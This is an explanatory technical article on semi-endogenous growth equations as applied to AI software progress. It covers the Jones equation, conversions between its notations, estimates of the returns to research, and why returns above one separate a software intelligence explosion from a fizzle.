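# Semi-endogenous growth equations for AI software progress: how they are written, estimated and tested

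## What the equation says and where it came from

A semi-endogenous growth equation relates the pace of technological progress to the amount of research being done and to how advanced the technology already is. Economists developed it in the 1990s to explain why incomes in rich countries keep rising. AI forecasters have since used it to study takeoff, the period in which AI systems would do more and more of the work of improving AI.

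A model of takeoff needs a rule that relates research effort to the rate of software improvement. A modeller can then estimate how much faster an AI company's software would improve, and whether the faster pace would last, if the company doubled its research staff or added a million copies of an AI system that can do the same job. Extending past trends cannot answer these questions, because human researchers produced those trends while their numbers grew at a particular rate.

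### Ideas as a shared stock

Growth economics has such a rule because it treats technology as a stock of ideas that researchers add to. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the fact that ideas, unlike most goods, are "nonrival", meaning that one person can use an idea without getting in the way of another's use. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a computer disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make it. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the firm's output, and the firm does not have to pay for the design again. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and this had produced a drive with 50% more capacity, its output of storage would have tripled, so doubling every input, including the design work, more than doubles output.

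Software fits this description closely. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that a million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per worker and on the total stock of ideas.

### Romer's rule and Jones's objection

Romer's rule for how the stock grows, slightly simplified in notation, is

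dA/dt = δ × H × A

where A is the stock of ideas, H is the skilled labour engaged in research, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × H. A constant number of researchers therefore produces constant growth. If 1,000 researchers raise A by 2% this year, the same 1,000 raise it by 2% in a century's time, although 2% of a much larger A is a much larger improvement. Romer's reason was that researchers build on what they inherit: an engineer today gets more done than an equally educated engineer of a hundred years ago, because the earlier engineer's successors solved so many design problems in between.

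Romer made the strong assumption that the help from past ideas grows exactly in proportion to A. He acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking, and he left the question to empirical work.

The rule's second consequence is easier to check. If the growth rate equals δ × H, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995) compared this prediction with data from four countries. In the United States, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost one million by the late 1980s. In Japan, it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Under the rule, growth should have risen several times over. Yet the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output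 that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, showed no distinct trend in the United States and Germany and fell in France and Japan.

Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit for the test. Jones considered this, but researcher numbers had climbed in all four countries, so adding them together leaves the mismatch with the rule in place. A companion article, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995), then kept most of Romer's account of why firms pay for research but changed the rule by which ideas accumulate.

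### The Jones equation

In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply to software, the Jones equation is

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, that is, the proportional improvement per year. The symbols on the right work as follows.

- A is the technology level. For the whole economy it is productivity; for AI it is the quality of the software as a single number, usually the output obtained per unit of computing.
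- I is research input, the effective amount of research effort applied at a given moment. In Romer's rule this was H.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed and absorbs the choice of units.
- β (beta) is the idea-difficulty exponent. It sets how fast a given research input loses its effect on the growth rate as A rises. With β = 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once A has doubled. With β = 0 they lose nothing.
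- λ (lambda) is the parallel-effort exponent. It sets how much the pace rises when more research goes on at the same time. With λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the pace; with λ = 0.5 it gives only about 41% more, because some teams duplicate the work of others.

Romer's rule is the special case β = 0 and λ = 1. Jones lets β be greater than zero, so each proportional gain takes more research than the last. Some of his papers use the exponent φ = 1 − β instead.

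### Steady-state growth

A steady state is a path on which A grows at a constant rate. The Jones equation allows one only under a particular condition. For the left-hand side to stay constant, the right-hand side must too, so the drag from A^(−β) has to cancel the push from I^λ exactly. A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, and I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of I. Setting the two equal gives

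growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I

Growth thus continues only as long as research input keeps growing. The model is called "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research input can grow. In an economy, that ultimately depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

If λ = 1 and β = 2, values chosen for easy arithmetic, then λ/β is one half. When a field's research input grows by 20% a year (compounding continuously), its technology level, A, grows by 10% a year in steady state. At that rate A doubles about every seven years, and research input has to quadruple over the same period to maintain the growth rate.

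Suppose the field stops adding researchers when A equals 1 and is growing by 10% a year. I is then constant, and the exact solution of the equation after t years is A = √(1 + 0.2t), with a growth rate of 0.10/(1 + 0.2t). The last column of the table gives A under Romer's rule for the same starting point.

| Years after the freeze | Growth rate, β = 2 | A, β = 2 | A, Romer's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
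| 0 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 2.5% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 0.6% | 4.0 | about 1,800 |

Progress never stops in the third column. The first doubling takes 15 years, however, and the second takes 60.

A one-off increase in effort has a similar effect. If the field doubles its researchers overnight and then goes back to expanding by 20% a year, growth jumps from 10% to 20% and gradually falls back to 10%. The technology level ends up about 41% higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. Many of them found the result unwelcome because it means a research subsidy cannot raise the long-run growth rate.

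Growth can take a very long time to return to its long-run rate, though. By Jones's accounting for the United States, population growth contributed only about 20% of economic growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of people to jobs, and a growing share of the workforce in research. None of these changes can continue forever, but together they have kept US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. So even where the Jones equation holds, its steady state may be a poor guide to the next few decades.

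### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Jones's 1995 finding has another possible explanation. *Growth* (Jones 1998), a review of the theory up to that point, describes a group of models in which a larger population produces a larger variety of goods. Extra researchers then spread over more product lines, so the number working on each line stays the same, and so does growth. Romer's rule could then still be right for any single product. Jones replied that this result requires the number of product lines to grow exactly as fast as population. If it grows more slowly, the mismatch with the data returns. If it grows faster, research per product falls and long-run growth again depends on population.

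Studying single product lines is a more direct way to decide between the two explanations. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did this for a range of industries, products and firms, alongside the US economy as a whole. For each case, they assembled data over time on the technology's growth rate and the effective number of researchers working on it. Dividing the first by the second gives research productivity, the proportional improvement per researcher. Research productivity would stay constant if β were zero and research effort counted one for one, but they found it falling sharply wherever they looked.

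Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. If λ = 1, a constant growth rate with an 18-fold rise in research input implies that A^β also rose 18-fold. Forty years at 35% raise the natural logarithm of A by about 14, and the logarithm of 18 is about 2.9, so β is about 2.9/14, or roughly 0.2, the value that Jones reports.

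For the US economy as a whole, the corresponding figure is β ≈ 3, again with λ = 1. The ratio λ/β is then about one third, so a doubling of research input has gone with roughly a third of a doubling in productivity. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, reports a ratio of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and a lower one from its own re-analysis.

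These two values of β are far apart. To keep its growth rate steady through one doubling of A, the chip industry needed about 15% more research input, while the US economy needed eight times its original input. It seems well supported across the cases that ideas get harder to find. For AI, the difference in how quickly they do so matters more, because it is so large that neither figure can simply be used for AI software.

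The sample is also limited, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledged, to cases where they could match a measure of progress with a measure of the research behind it. They gave up on the falling price of artificial light, for instance, because it drew on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they saw no way to count all of it. AI software presents the same difficulty because it draws on ideas and tools from many neighbouring fields.

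### From the economy to AI software

Applying the equation to AI requires a measure of A. Researchers usually use software efficiency, which rises when a program needs less computation to reach the same performance. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Later versions need less computation to match the playing strength of earlier ones, and the size of that reduction measures the software's progress.

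Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and triples its software efficiency has six times the effective compute, so it can train or run AI systems as if it had six times as many chips. Epoch AI attributes most of the past improvement in AI to the combined growth of these two factors.

A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress on a fixed stock of computer hardware. Epoch AI calls this a "software singularity", a term it takes from the researcher Tom Davidson. The opposite outcome is a fizzle, in which automated research speeds up progress at first but growth then slows. Holding hardware fixed makes the test strict, because in practice companies would keep adding chips, which could run more AI researchers.

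In the wider economy, research input depends on the number of researchers, which better technology does little to increase. Once AI systems do the research, each gain in software efficiency (A) raises research input (I) by letting the same chips do more research. Progress then accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

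## Defining the diminishing-returns exponent and translating between notations

A value of λ/β above 1 implies acceleration only if doubling A also doubles the research that AI systems can do. Many published estimates measure A in some other way. Authors also write the Jones equation in different forms and sometimes use the same letter for different exponents, so two papers can report different numbers for the same finding.

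### Three forms of one equation

The form closest to Romer's rule gives the absolute gain in technology per year:

dA/dt = θ × I^λ × A^φ

Some authors write δ for θ and R for I. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the absolute gain from a given research input changes as A rises. The gain rises in proportion to A if φ = 1, as Romer assumed, stays the same if φ = 0, and shrinks if φ is below zero.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth-rate form:

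(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(φ−1) × I^λ = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where β = 1 − φ

φ describes how a researcher's absolute contribution to A changes as A grows, and β describes how the proportional contribution changes. In a field with φ = 0.8, and therefore β = 0.2, a researcher adds more to A each year than a predecessor did but raises it by a smaller percentage.

A third form comes from adding up progress over time. Multiplying the growth-rate form by A^β gives

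A^(β−1) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ

By the chain rule, the left-hand side is 1/β times the rate of change of A^β. Integrating from time 0 to time t, as Erdil and colleagues do, gives the cumulative form:

A(t)^β = A(0)^β + βθ × (the sum of I^λ over the period)

Here β is the exponent for which A^β rises linearly with cumulative research. In the earlier example of a field that stops adding researchers, the formula gives A² = 1 + 0.2t. The cumulative form works only when β is above zero. Under Romer's rule, the logarithm of A replaces A^β.

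Most authors write the ratio λ/β as r and call it the returns to research. The conversions are β = 1 − φ = λ/r and φ = 1 − λ/r. The table applies these conversions to the two cases from Bloom and colleagues and to the threshold, first with λ = 1 and then with λ = 0.5.

| Case | λ | β | φ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Computer chips | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
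| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| US economy | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.33 |
| US economy | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses the growth-rate form but writes φ in place of β. A higher φ in *GATE* means that improvements get harder to find, whereas a higher φ in the level form means that they get easier. If λ = 1 and φ = 0.3 in *GATE*'s notation, r is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Treating the same 0.3 as the level form's φ would wrongly give 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4.

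*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses elasticities instead of either letter. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output from a 1% change in one input. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is φ, and its elasticity with respect to research effort is λ. The paper's "return to R&D" is the elasticity for research effort divided by one minus the elasticity for A, or λ/(1 − φ), which equals r. The paper does not assume that these elasticities are constant, so its r can change as software improves.

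### Returns per doubling of cumulative research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r in words, as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the cumulative research done on it. The cumulative form shows where this definition comes from. If λ = 1, the sum of I^λ is the total amount of research, for example in researcher-years. Once that total is large enough to make the starting term A(0)^β negligible, A^β is proportional to it. Each doubling of the total then produces 1/β doublings of A, and 1/β equals r because λ = 1.

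In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 2 research papers, the second 6 and the third 18. Each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, so 2^β = 3, which makes β about 1.58 and r about 0.63.

The running total of papers after each doubling is 2, 8 and 26, so it grows by a factor of 4 and then 3.25. An analyst who started counting at the first paper would infer an r of 0.50 from the second doubling and 0.59 from the third, and would get close to 0.63 only later. If the count includes one extra paper for the research already built into the software at the start, the totals are 1, 3, 9 and 27, and every doubling gives an r of 0.63.

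When λ is below 1, the effect of doubling total research input also depends on how the total doubled. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, count 200 people working for a year as twice the input of 100 people, with no allowance for duplicated work. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so that r = 1, and the starting term is negligible. If a field had employed twice as many researchers throughout its history, the sum of I^λ would be about 1.41 times as large. A varies with the square of that sum, so A would be twice as large, as the definition implies. But if the field instead kept its staff constant until its total research input had doubled, the sum of I^λ would double and A would quadruple.

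A field in steady state fits the definition, because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as I. In steady state, dividing the growth rate of A by that of I also gives r exactly. Erdil and colleagues found that outside steady state, this ratio still approximates r well if inputs keep rising and λ is large, but it can mislead when λ is small.

The number of AI researchers has grown roughly exponentially, so the verbal definition is a reasonable approximation for the past. It is less accurate once AI systems do the research, because research input then speeds up or slows down along with A. If I is proportional to A, the Jones equation implies that each doubling of cumulative input eventually produces 1/(1 + β − λ) doublings of A. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that is about 1.1, whereas λ/β is 1.2. The two figures are always on the same side of 1, so the verbal definition can still be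 used to tell whether progress accelerates.

Eth and Davidson support their definition partly by analogy with experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Transistors and solar panels have followed such curves for decades. The analogy is loose, as they acknowledge, because experience curves track units produced rather than research done.

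### What setting λ to 1 changes

Data from steady growth identify only the ratio of λ to β, so many authors set λ to 1, which makes β equal to 1/r. As the table above shows, a different λ changes β and φ but not r. A β from a paper that sets λ to 1 therefore cannot be combined with a λ from another source. For example, combining the chip industry's β of 0.2 with a λ of 0.5 would give an r of 2.5, half the value that the data support.

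The choice of λ also affects how abruptly the pace changes. If research input is proportional to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since r = λ/β, this factor equals 2^(λ(1/r − 1)).

Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 that ignores duplicated effort, which amounts to setting λ to 1. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, the fifth takes 100 days. With λ = 0.5 and the same r, each doubling takes only 16% longer, and the fifth takes about 54 days. A lower λ also makes acceleration more gradual. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last if λ = 1, and 79% as long if λ = 0.5.

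A forecast that sets λ to 1 can therefore get the direction of change right but make either outcome look too sudden. Davidson and Houlden, who use λ = 0.6, say they know of no good evidence on the value of λ.

### How r depends on the units of A

Measuring A relative to a different base year changes only the constant θ. Replacing A by a power of itself does more. Let B = A^k. A 1% rise in A is then a rise of about k% in B, so B grows k times as fast as A. Since A = B^(1/k), the Jones equation becomes

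(1/B) × dB/dt = kθ × B^(−β/k) × I^λ

The idea-difficulty exponent is now β/k and r is k times what it was, although the researchers have made the same discoveries in the same years. The parallel-effort exponent is still λ.

Such powers come up in AI because an improvement can affect a system's training and running costs differently. Davidson and Houlden illustrate this with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that developers with a fixed computing budget for training should increase a language model's size and the amount of training data in equal proportion.

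Suppose an algorithmic advance lets a model half the size perform equally well. The smaller model takes half as much compute to run. Training it takes half as much compute for each piece of data and half as much data, so the whole training run takes a quarter as much compute. Runtime efficiency, the work a trained model does per unit of compute, has doubled, while training efficiency has quadrupled.

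If every advance were like this, runtime efficiency would be the square root of training efficiency, and k would be 0.5. Davidson and Houlden start from a computer vision estimate of r = 1.4 for training efficiency, which would become 0.7 for runtime efficiency. But some advances reduce training and runtime compute about equally, and if all of them did, r would stay at 1.4. Davidson and Houlden settle on about 1.

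Davidson and Houlden also calculate an r for a measure closer to what people mean by "intelligence". They count a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI system would. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model and also run it more cheaply. They estimate that this is worth about two doublings in the number of copies, so k is 2 and r is 2.8. The evidence for this estimate is weak. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a k of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden describe their assumptions as speculative.

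An r for training efficiency, an r for runtime efficiency and an r for "intelligence" are therefore different numbers, even when they describe the same research. Averaging them or comparing each with 1 makes no sense unless they are converted first.

### The coupling exponent

The units of A can carry r across the threshold, so r alone cannot settle whether automated research would accelerate. It also depends on how much additional research each improvement makes possible. Suppose automated research input rises in proportion to A^c. The coupling exponent c is then the number of times research input doubles for each doubling of A. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives a growth rate proportional to

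A^(cλ − β)

Progress accelerates if cλ is greater than β, or in other words if c × λ/β is above 1.

This product does not depend on the units of A. If B = A^k, research input is proportional to B^(c/k), so switching from A to B divides c by k and multiplies λ/β by k. The table shows this for the figures above. It assumes that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of research input and that runtime efficiency is the square root of training efficiency.

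| What A measures | λ/β | c | c × λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Runtime efficiency | 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Equivalent number of parallel copies | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The usual condition that λ/β must exceed 1 is the special case c = 1. Epoch AI obtains it by measuring A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computing produces, which makes research input proportional to A by definition. (In its formula, c is the stock of compute, not an exponent.) It therefore warns that the threshold of 1 does not always have its usual significance for its own estimates. Its computer vision estimate concerns training efficiency, and its estimate for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, concerns how much data they need.

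A change of units cannot settle a disagreement about c, though. If better training methods only allowed a company to run more copies of an equally capable system, each doubling of training efficiency would produce between half a doubling and one doubling of research input, so c would be between 0.5 and 1. With λ/β at 1.4, the product of c and λ/β would be between 0.7 and 1.4, a range that includes the threshold. Counting gains in capability raises c to about 2 and the product to about 2.8. The value of λ/β comes from data on past research, but the higher value of c comes from a judgement about how much a better AI researcher is worth compared with an additional one.

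Cunningham and colleagues divide the coupling into two elasticities that researchers could measure separately. The first is how much AI capabilities improve when algorithms become more efficient, and the second is how much research effort rises when capabilities improve. Their product is c. The units of the capability score also cancel. For example, replacing the score with its square doubles the first elasticity and halves the second, which leaves c unchanged.

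### Checking a published value of r

Four questions establish what a published r means.

- What does A measure? A value for training efficiency needs a different c from a value for runtime efficiency. A must also be a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research input does, which is how Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing between a measure and its logarithm. For the chess engine Stockfish, Epoch AI converted gains in Elo rating, the points scale for chess players, into equivalent gains in computing time. Rating points rise roughly with the logarithm of computing time, and no value of k converts a logarithm into a power.
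- What does I measure? *GATE* uses dollars of investment. Epoch AI used the number of tests run on proposed changes to Stockfish, and the number of publishing authors in other fields. If spending grows twice as fast as staff, an r based on spending is half as large. Erdil and colleagues note that the choice matters most in a new field, where a narrow count of specialists starts from a low base and can grow much faster than a broad one.
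- Did the author set λ to 1? If so, r may be sound, but β is only 1/r under another name, and any forecast of how fast the pace changes depends on the assumption.
- Does research input include compute? Davidson and Houlden combine researchers' labour with the compute used for experiments, and give labour a weight α (alpha). Only labour grows when hardware is fixed, so they define r as αλ/β. Their central values of λ = 0.6, β = 0.25 and α = 0.5 give r = 1.2, although λ/β is 2.4. Cunningham and colleagues also count compute as part of research effort but leave r as λ/β, so the same discount appears in c. An estimate based on researcher numbers alone contains no such discount, and it may credit researchers with progress that came from larger experiments.

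## Why returns above one separate an explosion from a fizzle

The threshold at r = 1 applies when AI systems do all the research and the stock of hardware is fixed. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with a toy model based on their example in which successive doublings of software efficiency take 2, 6 and 18 research papers. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, so one researcher completes the first doubling in two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers, who complete the second doubling in three months, and then four, who complete the third in four and a half months. Progress slows because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, with only twice as many researchers to write them.

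If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in a month and a half. Every later doubling also takes three quarters as long as the one before. The durations 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on add up to 8 months, so in the model an unlimited number of doublings happens within 8 months. The pace would stay constant only if the number of papers needed doubled each time, along with the workforce.

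### Deriving the threshold

To derive the same result from the Jones equation, let A be the number of human-equivalent research hours that a unit of computing produces. The coupling exponent c is then 1, and research input is I = C × A, where C is the fixed stock of computing. Substituting this into the equation gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × (C × A)^λ = θC^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the AI systems do more research, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises over time if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

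To solve for the path of A, set A to 1 at the start and write s for the initial growth rate, θC^λ. The equation becomes

dA/dt = s × A^(1+λ−β)

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold for this r is also 1, but its values differ from those of λ/β. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.

Dividing both sides by A^(1+λ−β) and integrating gives a different kind of path in each of three cases. If r is above 1,

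A(t) = (1 − (λ−β)st)^(−1/(λ−β))

The expression in brackets falls to zero at t = 1/((λ−β)s), and A passes every finite level before then. This is hyperbolic growth, and that date is a mathematical singularity.

If r equals 1, A(t) = e^(st), which is steady exponential growth. An r of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might hold progress near this path by adding restrictions when it seemed too fast and lifting them when it seemed too slow.

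If r is below 1,

A(t) = (1 + (β−λ)st)^(1/(β−λ))

The growth rate is s/(1 + (β−λ)st), which falls towards zero. A still grows without limit, because it rises as a power of time.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found the same threshold for λ = 1, where it amounts to φ > 0. They also asked whether AI systems doing research would face the same diminishing returns as people. People face them partly because they must learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI system that can absorb far more of the existing knowledge might avoid this. But if ideas get harder to find because researchers have already taken the easy ones, AI systems would face the same problem. An r estimated from human research could therefore be too low for AI research, though nobody knows by how much.

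### An example on each side of the threshold

Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes three months. With λ = 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 3/(1 − 0.933), or about 45 months. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last. The second case is close to what Erdil and colleagues estimated for the chess engine Stockfish, a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48.

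| Doublings completed | Gain in A | Months, r = 1.2 | Months, r = 1 | Months, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 32 times | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 22 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 34 | 60 | 125 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion times | 42 | 120 | 627 |
| No limit | infinite | 45 | never | never |

The first five doublings of A take about 13 months with r = 1.2 and 17 months with r = 0.8. After a year, A has risen about 23-fold in the first case and 12-fold in the second. After three years, it has risen about 12 million-fold and 500-fold.

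The two paths would be hard to tell apart in the first year. Each doubling takes 7% less or 7% more time than the one before, depending on the path, and measurements of software progress are much less precise than that. Epoch AI estimates that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, a figure Eth and Davidson cite. A company would also change its staff, hardware and choice of projects during the year, and any of these could alter the pace by more than 7%.

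### What r does not settle

The pace of change depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden's central values also give an r of 1.2, but after their discount for experimental compute, the exponent on AI labour is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so the difference is 0.05 instead of 0.1. With a first doubling of three months, A would then diverge after about 88 months instead of 45.

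A faster start shortens the whole timetable in proportion. If the first doubling took one month instead of three, the path with r = 1.2 would diverge after 15 months instead of 45. The constant θ and the stock of hardware affect the path only through this starting speed. Doubling the fixed stock of chips at the outset would leave r unchanged but raise the initial growth rate by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so the path would diverge after about 30 months.

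The value of r also does not determine how large the gains will be. An r above 1 implies unlimited growth only if it stays above 1, and Eth and Davidson expect it to fall as software approaches the physical limits of what a given amount of hardware can do. If r dropped below 1 after A had doubled five times, the explosion would have raised A 32-fold, and a fizzle can also produce a gain of that size.

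The gains are also in how much research the hardware can do, which may not make the AI more intelligent. Ord calls the model's result a "labour explosion" for this reason. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But he doubts that today's kinds of AI system could master every intellectual task even with unlimited computing, especially tasks with no clean way to score an answer.

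A fizzle can still be large. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the first five doublings take about 300 days. They tentatively compare this 32-fold gain with a year of recent improvement in leading AI systems, including the contribution of more and better hardware. On the same assumptions, the slowdown becomes obvious only after the first year, with a gain of about fourfold in the second year and less than threefold in the third. But these gains would start from AI systems that could already do all of an AI company's research.

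### Growing hardware

A fizzle on fixed hardware slows down indefinitely. If the hardware available to AI researchers keeps growing, progress settles at a steady rate instead. Let the stock of computing grow at rate g. Research input, C × A, then grows at g plus the growth rate of A. In steady state A grows r times as fast as research input, so

growth rate of A = r × (g + growth rate of A)

Solving for the growth rate of A gives

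growth rate of A = r/(1 − r) × g

With r = 0.8, software improves four times as fast as hardware grows. Hardware growing at rate g makes research input grow at rate g, which makes software grow at 0.8g. That software growth adds 0.8g to the growth of research input, which adds 0.64g to software growth, and so on, for a total of 0.8g + 0.64g + 0.512g + … = 4g. If humans did all the research and their number grew at rate g, software would grow at only 0.8g.

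In the earlier example, software's doubling time starts at three months and lengthens without limit on fixed hardware. If hardware doubled every 16 months, software's doubling time would level off at about four months. This would still count as a fizzle under the usual test, which holds hardware fixed, but software would improve about eightfold every year as long as hardware kept growing at that rate and r stayed at 0.8.

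The multiple rises steeply as r approaches 1. It is 1 at r = 0.5, 4 at r = 0.8 and 9 at r = 0.9, so a modest error in estimating r can more than double the predicted rate of software progress. At r = 1 or above there is no steady state, and any growth in hardware makes software progress accelerate.

Hardware growth may depend on software. Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which better technology raises output, some of the output is invested in more capital, and the capital does the research. If output rises with capital to the power of one third, growth in this model diverges once r exceeds two thirds. The threshold of 1 therefore applies to an explosion sustained by software alone. Epoch AI likewise notes that software and hardware together could produce hyperbolic growth under much weaker conditions.

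### Rival definitions of an explosion

Writers on AI define "explosion" in at least three ways. Under the strictest definition, the technology level reaches infinity in finite time, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type II growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. They interpret the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as Type II and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 as Type I.

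A looser definition of an explosion requires only sustained acceleration. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes accelerating AI progress that leads to a rapid increase in capabilities, without requiring anything to become infinite. Under the Jones equation with fixed hardware, the two definitions are equivalent because any path that keeps accelerating also diverges.

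In slightly different models, growth can accelerate without reaching a singularity. If r is exactly 1 and hardware grows exponentially, the growth rate of A rises in proportion to C^λ. It increases forever but is never infinite, which makes this a Type I explosion. Ord shows that this can also happen on fixed hardware if dA/dt is proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A. That could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. He also describes a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, growth would keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite, so rising growth rates are not evidence of an approaching singularity.

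*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines acceleration at a single moment. It uses the ratio of how much a small gain in AI capability raises later research productivity to how much harder the gain makes further progress. If the ratio is above 1, the effect of the gain grows from one development cycle to the next. When capability is the logarithm of A and the exponents are constant, the ratio equals r. The ratio can pass 1 without any visible jump in the pace of progress, and a company with enough people and computing can progress quickly while its ratio is still below 1. Burtsev also shows that improvements passing between companies can push the ratio above 1 for the whole field even when it is below 1 for each company alone.

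Davidson and Houlden measure a software intelligence explosion by how many years of AI progress better software alone would compress into one year. They count those years at the recent rate of progress, which comes from computing and software together. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

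This definition can include a fizzle and exclude the early part of an explosion. Eth and Davidson's rough figure for one year of progress is a 30-fold gain, so three years of progress is a 27,000-fold gain. With r = 0.8 and a first doubling of two weeks, A grows more than 27,000-fold in the first year, although every doubling takes longer than the last. The path with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of three months grows only 23-fold in its first year, and the first 12-month period that meets the definition begins after about 26 months.

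| Path | Infinite in finite time? | Keeps accelerating? | Three years of progress in one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2, fixed hardware, first doubling in 3 months | Yes | Yes | Yes, after about two years |
| r = 1, hardware growing exponentially | No | Yes | Yes, eventually |
| r = 0.8, fixed hardware, first doubling in 2 weeks | No | No | Yes, in the first year |

The calendar measure is the most useful of the three for a government or company estimating how much time it would have to react. But it requires a starting speed and an estimate of how long the pace would last, and data on past returns provide neither. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced progress every year.

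### What a mathematical infinity means for a real system

In the equation, A is the research done per unit of computing, so an infinite A would mean doing research with no computing. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects the quantity in these models to become infinite. Something outside the model must have made the equation fail by the date of the singularity, but the equation could still describe events well before then. In the example with r = 1.2, A rises a trillion-fold in the first 42 months, so a model that failed only after that would have correctly described nearly everything of practical interest.

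A company needs time to turn research into a better AI researcher, and Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. The Jones equation implicitly sets it to zero, because in the equation every improvement in software immediately increases the amount of research. In the example, the 40th doubling would take about six days and the 100th a little over two hours, which leaves little time to train a new system.

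Suppose that the company can put better software to work only once every three months, so research input is constant in between. The cumulative form of the Jones equation then gives the gain in each generation:

(new A)^β = (old A)^β + βθ × (C × old A)^λ × generation time

By month 45, when A would have been infinite, it has instead reached a little over a million times its starting level, and its growth is still accelerating. Once the second term on the right is much larger than the first, the new A is proportional to the old A raised to the power λ/β, which is r. With r = 1.2, each generation eventually multiplies the logarithm of A by about 1.2. The threshold at r = 1 therefore still separates acceleration from slowdown, but A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

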